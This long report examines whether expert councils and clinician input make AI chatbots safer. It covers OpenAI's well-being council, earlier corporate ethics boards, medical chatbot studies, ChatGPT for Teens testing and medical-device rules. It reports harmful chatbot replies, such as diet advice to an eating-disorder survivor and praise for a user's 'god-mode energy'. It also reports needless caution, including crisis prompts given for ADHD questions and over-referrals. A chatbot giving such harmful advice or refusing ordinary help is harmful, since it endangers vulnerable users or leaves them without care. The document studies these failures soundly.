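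The members did show some independence, at least in this case. Although OpenAI had chosen all of them and they had advised it for only a few months, they opposed a plan that its chief executive had announced personally.

### Four earlier boards

In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health division, which was building an app that alerted hospital staff to kidney injury. The reviewers used their budget to hire outside security experts. Their annual reports, published in 2017 and 2018, both criticised the company on some points. In the second, they asked how DeepMind Health could guarantee that Alphabet would not one day tell it to break its promises. A few months later Google announced that it would take over the team behind the app, and the panel ended.

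Google announced an eight-member AI ethics council in late March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, before its first meeting. More than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member had resigned. Because the council never advised on anything, its failure is evidence only about how Google chose the members.

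The board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a better record at first. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand and asked him not to make it. Nine members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project within days of the announcement.

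Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and by 2022 the council included around 100 outside organisations working on problems such as child exploitation, suicide and harassment. The members were volunteers and had no say over individual posts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. That December, three members resigned in protest at the company's direction, and a few days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before it was due to meet.

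| Part of power | DeepMind Health reviewers, 2016–2018 | Google AI ethics council, 2019 | Axon ethics board, to June 2022 | Twitter council, 2016–2022 | OpenAI council, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| What they saw | Enough for an outside security audit | Nothing, as it never met | Some products still in development | What the company brought to them | Briefings; no published right to data |
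| When the company asked | Mostly after work with hospitals had begun | Never | Before the police trial; only just before the schools announcement | Before some changes | Early on parental controls; three months after the adult-mode announcement |
| Whether they could publish | Yes, in annual reports | Google planned a summary | Yes, in reports and statements | Members spoke for themselves | No published right |
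| Whether the company had to answer | No known duty, but it responded | No | No known duty, but it did over face recognition | No | No published duty |
| Whether they could stop a release | No | No | No | No | No |

In all five cases, the company chose the members and the body could not stop a release (first and last rows). Three closed altogether because the company dissolved them or reorganised the work they were reviewing, and their members could not prevent it. A council can have good access and the right to publish, as DeepMind's reviewers did, and still disappear in a reorganisation.

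Axon's board is the closest comparison for OpenAI's. Both opposed a plan that the chief executive then pursued anyway, and both companies later retreated. Axon paused within days, while OpenAI took about two months after the January meeting. Axon may have moved faster partly because its board could speak publicly as soon as it was overruled. But Tasers in schools would have caused an outcry whatever the board did, and OpenAI had a product to delay, while Axon had little more than an idea. The comparison suggests that publicity strengthens an adviser's objection, but two cases are too few to measure the effect.

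Members can also use resignation as leverage only once. The nine who left Axon's board in June 2022 no longer saw the company's products. The members of OpenAI's council who stayed after January could advise on the trusted-contact feature, which might help someone in danger. Whether they were right to stay depends on how much they changed the feature, which only they and OpenAI know.

### The case for advice without power

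One good reason for a company to keep its council advisory is accountability. If a council could approve a release and a user then died, the company could tell a court or the user's family that independent experts had cleared the product. Those experts would have made the decision without controlling the engineering, the budget or the monitoring afterwards. OpenAI gives up that excuse in advance by writing that it remains accountable, so the families now suing it don't have to argue about whether a council member shares the blame.

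This works only if outsiders can find out what the advice was. Suppose OpenAI had launched adult mode in February and the Journal had never heard about the January meeting. OpenAI would still have been responsible in principle, but nobody outside the company could have asked why it had overruled all its advisers. The public would have known only that a company with a well-being council had released an erotic chatbot, and some people would have assumed the council approved.

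Another reason to keep a council's advice private is that people speak more freely, and a company will show more of an unfinished product to advisers who won't publish what they see. The council member who warned of a "sexy suicide coach" might have chosen duller words for a published report, and those might have made less of an impression on the people in the room. The leak also gives OpenAI's executives a reason to tell the council less.

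DeepMind's reviewers are a partial answer to this, since they got enough access to criticise the company in detail even though both sides knew the reviewers would publish. The arrangement may have been easier for hospital software than it would be for chatbots, because a chatbot company's rivals would want to read about its unreleased products.

When a company decides whether to allow erotica, experts in well-being can estimate how many users might become dependent and how badly this would affect them. But they have no special authority on how much risk an adult may choose to take, or on whether millions of people should lose something they would enjoy because it would harm a small number. People who spend their careers studying harm may also give it more weight than others would. Altman's appeal to adult freedom was reasonable, even if it was convenient for a company that expected to make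 money from erotica.

These are reasons to leave the final decision with the company, but they don't require it to keep the council's advice secret afterwards. OpenAI could hold its discussions in private, then publish each formal recommendation with its reply once it had decided. For adult mode, the record might have been a single page stating that all eight members advised against the feature, that OpenAI intended to proceed, and why. OpenAI would still have been free to decide, and the members' advice would have become public without a leak. But OpenAI might also have become more careful about which questions it put to the council, and outsiders couldn't have known which ones it left out.

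## Whether more expert input would have prevented the failures

Having a psychiatrist, teacher or geriatrician on the team may not prevent a chatbot from harming someone. The team might not use what these specialists know, or their knowledge might not fit the users. Models may also become safer for reasons that have little to do with specialists.

### Clinicians on the author list

Some of the most direct evidence against the idea that more expert input would have helped comes from medical imaging. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez et al., 2022) reviewed 68 papers on models meant to show doctors how they reach a conclusion. Such a model might follow the steps of a published guideline for reading mammograms instead of giving only a verdict. Of the 68 papers, 33 had a clinician on the study team and among the authors. Of those 33, 39% built documented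 clinical knowledge, such as a guideline, into the model, compared with 44% of the papers without a clinician.

In this small sample, the gap amounts to one or two papers. It suggests that having a clinician on the team made little difference, but it doesn't show that clinicians made the models worse. None of the 68 papers reported studying what future users needed before building the model, and only three evaluated it with those users, so a radiologist could be an author without anyone asking her how she reads a scan.

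More encouragingly, among papers in the same review that named or implied clinicians as the model's users, 47% used clinical knowledge, compared with 18% of those that didn't say who the model was for. Thinking about a particular user may lead a team to find out what that user knows, although teams that care about clinical practice might do both anyway. The review measured design choices rather than harm, so it can't show whether the models that used guidelines were safer.

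### Watson for Oncology and Tessa

Experts were closely involved in building Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York from 2012. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Specialists at the hospital taught it which treatments belonged in each group.

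In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was invented, and the hospital said the example came from testing. According to the documents, IBM had also trained the system largely on invented patients, and its recommendations for each cancer reflected the views of only one or two specialists.

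Doctors' agreement with the system varied widely elsewhere. At a hospital in India, its suggestions for breast cancer matched those of the hospital's specialists in 93% of cases. At a hospital in South Korea, its suggestions for colon cancer matched in only about half, partly because Korean guidelines and insurance rules differ from American ones. Agreement doesn't prove that either side was right, but suggesting a treatment is of little use if the patient's insurance won't cover it.

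Experts had real control over Watson for Oncology's content, but there were too few of them, they came from one wealthy hospital, and they mostly judged hypothetical patients. More specialists from the same hospital would probably have repeated the same preferences. Korean oncologists and the records of real patients would have added more.

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, failed for a different reason. Specialists designed it to deliver a prevention programme, and it could reply only with text that people had written for it. In a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape after three and six months than those on a waiting list.

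The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. In May 2023 a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder published replies in which Tessa advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed and to weigh herself weekly. The charity took the chatbot down. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, attributes the failure to AI that was added late to the rule-based chatbot and bypassed its safeguards. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added the AI. Cass said its contract allowed this, while the charity said nobody had consulted it.

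Any of Tessa's designers would have recognised the diet advice as dangerous. Their knowledge had shaped the original product, but they had no control over the update. The case supports keeping specialists involved more than it supports doing without them. Still, Tessa was safe at first partly because it was limited to prepared sentences, which kept it from inventing a diet but also from answering most questions. The specialists' success with it is therefore weak evidence that they could have made a language model equally safe.

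### What the experts don't know

Professional knowledge about chatbots is incomplete. Diel and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, stress that how often chatbots cause harm is unknown. A psychiatrist sees the patients who come to her clinic, but not the people a chatbot helped or the people it harmed who never sought treatment.

Part of the difficulty is that people rarely investigate whether software contributed to a harm. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) points out that after a catastrophe few people will search the patient's chat history, which is how Thongbue Wongbandue's family nearly missed the chatbot's part in his death. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of software that advises patients how urgently they need care,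 found no study reporting a serious adverse event caused by the software. But in one of those studies, 53% of the patients classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. The software may have overstated the urgency, or the patients may have ignored good advice.

Research on mental health and education has similar gaps. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies and found few evaluations in real healthcare settings. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This fits the teachers' rule about hints but doesn't settle how many hints a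 chatbot should give or to whom.

Whether a company should delay a product on such evidence depends on what the expert is claiming. Specialists didn't need a trial of chatbots to know that someone with a history of anorexia shouldn't receive a diet plan, because the danger is the same whoever suggests it. But if a psychiatrist claims that an hour a day with a chatbot makes people lonelier, her clinical experience is a much poorer guide, because she can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. The company should test her claim, and it usually has the data to do so.

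### Better models and the cost of caution

Chatbots can also improve a great deal without much specialist input. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023) gave several systems the details of 37 emergency patients and compared their advice on urgency with doctors' advice. The older GPT-3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 22%. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before it announced its work with 170 mental health clinicians, so most of that improvement probably came from a more capable model.

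General models have since caught up with some specialised products. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 60 written medical cases. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI developed alongside its physician-written test HealthBench, had scored 80.0% on the same cases in an earlier study. The difference is about one case in 60.

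That result casts some doubt on the idea that a health product is safer because doctors helped build it, but it doesn't compare expert input with none. OpenAI's general models have also learned from physicians' grades, and Anthropic and Google may have consulted their own doctors.

In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the rule-based NHS 111 symptom checker sent a patient with a dangerous form of glaucoma to a nurse's phone line. The chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection, which NHS 111 classified correctly. Five emergencies are too few to rank the systems, but the glaucoma case shows that clinical rules can miss an emergency that a general-purpose model recognises.

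However, a model that knows more medicine won't necessarily help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or their usual sources. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. The models are now old, but a frightened person will still leave out important facts, and much of what a good clinician adds is knowing which question to ask next.

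Expert caution can also do harm. Ada, a symptom checker whose medical content doctors maintain, was the safest system in the 2023 comparison. It gave unsafe advice in only 14% of cases but was too cautious in nine of the 37, compared with one for GPT-4. Needless caution sends people to crowded clinics and may lead them to ignore the next warning. It can also make a chatbot useless. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, instructions that made models less harmful also made their advice harder for patients to act on.

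For someone who can't afford a doctor, a chatbot's refusal may mean no help at all. Girish Nadkarni, whose research group has criticised ChatGPT Health, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited. A panel of only harm specialists could easily overlook the people a refusal leaves without help.

Yet clinicians don't simply want more warnings. One of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away. A company afraid of lawsuits may have its chatbot recommend a doctor after every question, whereas a good clinician knows when a patient can wait. Experts could make a chatbot more or less cautious, depending partly on whether the company asks them to mark needless referrals as mistakes too.

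### Tests of ChatGPT before and after consultation

Measuring whether expert advice improved a chatbot requires testing it before and after. Draelos and colleagues provide a useful baseline. In late 2024 they put 222 questions that patients commonly ask to each of four chatbots, without added instructions. Fifteen physicians graded the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated 5% of the replies from Anthropic's Claude as unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. The share with any serious fault, including a missing fact or question, ranged from 22% for Claude to 43% for Llama.

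Only one physician graded each question, so the exact rates depend on how strict that physician was. Someone could measure the change by putting the same questions to today's chatbots, but not by using figures from other tests. For example, *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* reported that 5% of ChatGPT's replies about diabetic nerve pain were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Its questions were different and may have been easier, so the difference between 5% and 13% doesn't establish that chatbots have improved.

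Tests since OpenAI consulted clinicians in 2025 have had mixed results. In October, OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer bad replies. In November, Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that leading chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. The improvement wasn't limited to ChatGPT, so it is hard to attribute to the clinicians OpenAI consulted.

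In another test that autumn, a psychiatrist and a psychologist in Britain played patients in conversations with ChatGPT. When one said he was invincible and could walk through traffic, ChatGPT praised his "god-mode energy", according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). A few conversations show that the failure can still happen, but not how often it does. It is also unclear whether the version they tested was from before or after the October update.

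*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most prominent test of a product built with physicians' help. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend played down the symptoms, producing 960 replies. In 33 of the 64 replies to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended seeing a doctor to 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

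The 52% is less general than it sounds because it comes from two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The test also required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on another asthma case in different formats. It chose the emergency department in four of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

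Free replies weren't always better, though. On the original emergency cases, the six general models made the error in 17% of replies to the original prompt and 50% of free replies. All the errors in free replies were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as too slow. It would be hard to certify a system as safe or unsafe from one percentage when its failures depend so much on the form of the answer.

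A result about suicide is harder to explain by the format. One patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 replies when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results, although the danger was the same. According to Healthcare Brew, OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But a crisis banner is neither, and people in an emergency will use the product anyway.

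### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 as a set of stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians had already been grading its models' replies for some time, and its council included specialists in child development, though it isn't clear which features they recommended. Common Sense Media's research arm had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after.

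Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 contained.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
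| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could be chance, but the disappearance of questions could not be. In one prompt, a teenager wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. A clinician would immediately want to know where the friend was.

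OpenAI may have removed questions to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, a goal that specialists in emotional dependence would probably support. If so, a rule based on one profession's knowledge removed questions that another profession relies on. The tests can't confirm this, but a company could miss this kind of conflict if it consulted each group separately.

Some replies were much better. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked for a minimum number of calories, ChatGPT refused to give one and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Tessa had failed at almost the same task. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. They also found ChatGPT needlessly cautious, because it offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one.

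The homework results are less ambiguous. ChatGPT has a Study mode that gives hints and asks questions. In the teen version, this mode often offered a "Show me the answer" button. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, usually after reminding the teenager that the mode existed. Before the launch, it completed about 80% of assignments. OpenAI says the button gives teenagers a choice about how they learn.

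The institute also reported that parents received no alerts during explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI replied that a parent's account must be linked to the teenager's for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press much of the testing may have ended before then, "making their findings inaccurate". The institute said some accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI's objection weakens the finding about alerts, but it doesn't explain the finished homework or the missing questions.

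Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" on the features parents would care about (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The organisation gave the product its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, although it receives money from OpenAI, which might have made it lenient. Its testers did not measure how often they agreed with one another. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, in which case the teen settings might not have caused the differences in the table.

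### Finding a cause without a controlled comparison

Running the same prompts on ordinary adult accounts could have helped separate the two explanations. If questions had also disappeared from those replies, the change would probably have come from the model. If they had disappeared only for teenagers, the teen settings would be the more likely cause. Even then, nobody outside OpenAI would know whether an expert had recommended the change, opposed it or never heard of it.

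None of the tests described here compares two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much experts contributed. A company could run such a test by training two versions of the same base model on the same number of examples. Psychiatrists would write and grade the examples for one version, and skilled writers without clinical training would do so for the other. Clinicians who had worked on neither version would then grade the replies without knowing which version produced them, counting needless referrals as well as dangerous advice. This would measure the value of experts in fine-tuning, but not the value of an expert who persuades the company not to build a product at all.

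Without such an experiment, researchers can still trace individual failures and ask what an expert would have changed. The evidence that expert input would have helped is strongest for Tessa. Eating disorder specialists already knew that the diet advice was dangerous, a few test conversations could have revealed it, and the charity withdrew the chatbot once it found out. If the specialists had reviewed the update, they would probably have stopped it.

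It is less clear whether more expert input would have prevented the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. A psychiatrist would have said that normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, but might never have thought to add blood tests to the message and see whether the banner disappeared. Finding that fault took both clinical knowledge and a tester's habit of changing one detail at a time.

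More advice from teachers would probably have made little difference to the homework button. OpenAI already knew the rule about hints, having built Study mode around it, but chose to let pupils skip the hints. Its testers had also sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update before the company released it. In such cases the company needs a reason or an obligation to act on what it has already heard.

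Judgements like these are easier to make after a failure, when everyone can see what the expert should have warned about. A company could check how much its experts foresee by asking them to write down, before each launch, which failures they expect and how often. After a few launches, it would know which warnings had come true and which failures nobody had predicted.

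## Arrangements that give experts power over a release

Medicine has long had companies that want to go ahead despite a specialist's warning. Some medical rules require them to record or answer the warning before or while patients use a product. The table compares three of these arrangements, none of which gives a clinician an outright veto.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What triggers a review | What record it leaves | Whether it covers general chatbots |
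|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's clinical safety standards | A registered clinician approves the safety case; senior managers authorise release | A new product, a change to it or a reported incident | Hazard log and safety case report | Only when a health or care organisation uses one in care |
| Data monitoring committees | The committee recommends; the trial's sponsor decides | Analyses scheduled beforehand, or an unexpected danger | Charter, minutes and written recommendations | Only if someone tests one in a clinical trial |
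| US design controls for medical devices | The manufacturer, subject to government inspection | Planned stages of design, and later changes | Design and development file | Only if the chatbot counts as a medical device |

### England's clinical safety officers

Two standards cover software that the National Health Service in England uses in patient care. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician with current professional registration and training in risk management. An officer who approves something she knows is dangerous may have to answer to her professional regulator as well as her employer.

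Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer relatives' questions. The officer and the developers would start a hazard log, and one entry might be that the chatbot mistakes delirium for dementia. They would record how this could happen (a daughter doesn't mention when the confusion began) and what harm could follow (nobody treats the infection causing the delirium). After rating the harm's severity and likelihood, they would add a safeguard, such as making the chatbot ask when the confusion began, and rate the risk again. The safety case report would then set out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to use.

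The officer approves the report, but senior managers authorise the release. Her power comes mainly from the customer. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, states that NHS organisations must not buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case, or use it without one of their own.

The law behind this is weaker than it sounds. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018 and organisations must only "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, and in February 2026 it became possible to extend that duty to software suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises the standards. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS's *Clinical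 Risk Management*. The national review also says that the current standards don't adequately address AI, and that developers now update software continually instead of delivering it once.

The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes DCB0129 as specific to the NHS in England. A hospital that installs a chatbot for relatives would therefore need a safety case, but neither standard protects a daughter who asks ChatGPT at home about her mother.

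Many NHS organisations don't follow the standards. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them, and 178 supplied figures on 14,747 uses of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where the organisation could report on safety documents, 17% of uses had both safety cases and 70% had neither. A hospital that can't find a safety case isn't using it to manage risk, though a missing document doesn't prove that the product is dangerous, and the manufacturer may hold one that the hospital has lost.

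A follow-up by the same researchers, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, suggests why. Nobody routinely enforced the standards, and organisations had, on average, the equivalent of about one full-time safety officer. Their comments suggested that even this was an overestimate, because officers usually did the work on top of another job. In 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role and had the authority to object but little time to read a hazard log.

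### Committees that can recommend stopping a trial

A data monitoring committee reviews the results of a clinical trial while the trial is running. Its members are mostly clinicians, with at least one statistician. Often only they can compare how patients on the new drug and in the control group are doing, because a company that saw those figures early might change the trial in its own favor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets out how such a committee should work. The trial's sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, can appoint and pay the members, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to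 Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). US rules require a committee only for some emergency trials in which patients can't give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm.

Before the trial starts, or at least before anyone analyses its results, the committee and sponsor agree a written charter. It states when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. Planning the analyses in advance also guards against false positives. If a committee checks a useless drug five times, and each time accepts a result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding at least once that the drug works. Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each check.

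The thresholds for stopping a clinical trial early usually differ for benefit and harm. The FDA considers it appropriate "to demand less proof of harm" than of benefit. It also wants the committee monitoring the trial to see the evidence of benefit when judging harm, since patients might reasonably accept a side effect from a drug that keeps them alive.

After each meeting, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and gives its reasons in writing. The sponsor makes the decision, but the FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over. A company that continued after a recommendation to stop would have to assume that the FDA would eventually read the recommendation.

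The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, shows how this can work for a rare harm. One of its trials gave about 16,600 women either hormone replacement therapy or a placebo. The organisers knew that the hormones might cause breast cancer and set a limit for it in advance. In 2002, after an average of about five years, the committee recommended stopping the trial because breast cancer had crossed that limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. Each year, about 38 in every 10,000 women on hormones developed breast cancer, compared with 30 on placebo. A short A/B test would have missed a difference that small. The committee found it because someone had named the harm beforehand and the trial had followed the women for years. The sponsor was a government institute, which had less reason to resist the advice than a company selling the pills.

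An ordinary A/B test of a chatbot doesn't count as a clinical trial, so a chatbot company has no duty to appoint such a committee.

### Design controls for medical devices

A manufacturer subject to design controls must write down what users need and turn those needs into requirements it can test. It must also review the design at planned stages, check that the device meets the requirements, and then check that it works for the people who will use it. A device can meet its requirements and still not work for its users. For example, Google's eye-screening model graded photographs accurately, but many clinics in Thailand couldn't darken the room to take good ones.

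FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard, since 2 February 2026. Under eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system*, the standard's design clause applies to all medium-risk and high-risk devices and to low-risk devices automated with software. If a manufacturer breaks the rules, its device is legally "adulterated", so the FDA can act against the device and the people responsible. Inspectors may now also read internal audits and management review reports, which the old rules kept from them. A psychiatrist whose objection appears in a management review would have some reason to think an outsider might see it.

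The new rules are vaguer about who must attend a design review. The rule they replaced, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), required someone not directly responsible for the stage under review, along with any specialists needed. ISO 13485 calls for the departments concerned and other specialists but doesn't repeat the requirement for an independent person. Neither version gives a clinician the right to stop a release. According to an attendee's blog notes on an *FDA Town Hall* (2026), the agency expects review teams to decide independently, but such notes are weak evidence of policy.

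American law defines a medical device largely by the use its maker intends. A company that sells a general chatbot and states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment can therefore usually stay outside medical device rules, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Australia's regulator takes a stricter position, which Williams and colleagues describe as follows: a general-purpose AI system used for a medical purpose may be a medical device, and its developer must either prevent people from seeking health support through it or show that it is safe for that use.

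### Three warning systems for sepsis

Hospital software that warns of sepsis offers some evidence on whether sharing authority with clinicians helps. The three best-known systems are older than today's chatbots and work quite differently, so they are useful mainly as historical examples.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, in its emergency department in 2018. Clinicians helped decide what the model should count as sepsis and how staff should use it. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores and phoned the emergency doctor about high-risk patients, so the doctor didn't get another pop-up alert.

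Clinicians at Johns Hopkins changed when its sepsis warning system, TREWS, alerted them. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used the system. Clinicians wanted to confirm a warning by examining the patient, which they can't do before symptoms appear, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign that an organ was failing. An engineer judged only on how early the model detected sepsis would probably have made it alert sooner. Clinicians could also question the design and adjust the alerts to suit their patients.

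Across five hospitals, staff recorded an assessment of 89% of the system's alerts. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for most other systems without dedicated staff. Adams and colleagues (2022) later studied patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. The study was not randomized, so staff may have responded fastest to the clearest cases. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded a company to sell the system.

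Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold a sepsis model to hospitals across the United States. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

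These results fit the idea that clinicians should have a say in the design, but the systems also differed in many other ways. Duke and Johns Hopkins built theirs for their own hospitals and trained the staff, while Epic supplied a single model to hospitals with very different patients. Outsiders tested Epic's model, whereas the developers were involved in most of the research on the other two. The studies also measured different things, and Wong and colleagues didn't examine how many clinicians Epic had consulted.

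Epic overhauled its model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. In 2025 researchers tested Duke's model on records from four emergency departments in Ohio, where it scored between 0.91 and 0.96. Clinicians at those hospitals had not designed it, so a good model can evidently work without local clinicians having authority over it. But a test on old records can't show whether doctors would have acted on the warnings, and the phone calls at Duke and the delayed alerts at Johns Hopkins were meant to get doctors to act.

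### New rules and agreements for AI

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs over many conversations, so it may well include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The operator must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. People harmed by a violation can sue.

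To comply with this law, an operator needs someone who knows the evidence, but the law doesn't require that person's approval for the protocol or a new model. A company could publish a sound protocol and still release a product like ChatGPT Health, whose crisis banner disappeared when testers added normal blood results.

A 2025 Illinois law gives clinicians power over the care of individual patients, but not over the release of an AI system. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state, and they must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. A company can face a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation. The law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy, though people may still use one as a therapist.

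Williams and colleagues propose a broader test for regulators, which they call alignment plausibility. They borrow the idea from medicine, where a manufacturer is expected to show results and explain how a treatment could plausibly work. An AI developer would have to argue, with evidence for each part, that a product's stated values, training and monitoring after release are together consistent with good outcomes for patients. The argument would cover one product for a particular use and population, because filters and other features can change how the same model behaves.

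The values would come from a "clinical constitution" written with help from professional bodies and people who have experienced mental illness. If monitoring revealed a problem, the developer would have to revise the values or the training. If clinicians found that a man's delusions hardened over a month of conversations, for example, their finding would count against the company's case for keeping the product on sale.

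The proposal is less specific about who decides. Developers would choose most of the measurements, although a regulator could set minimum requirements. Williams and colleagues concede that the science of measuring alignment is far less developed than the physiology behind a drug application. They want regulators to adopt the standard now to encourage that research. Until the measurements improve, however, a regulator could accept a well-written argument that isn't true. Requiring a named clinician to approve the case, as England does, would at least give someone outside the engineering team a reason to look for its weak points.

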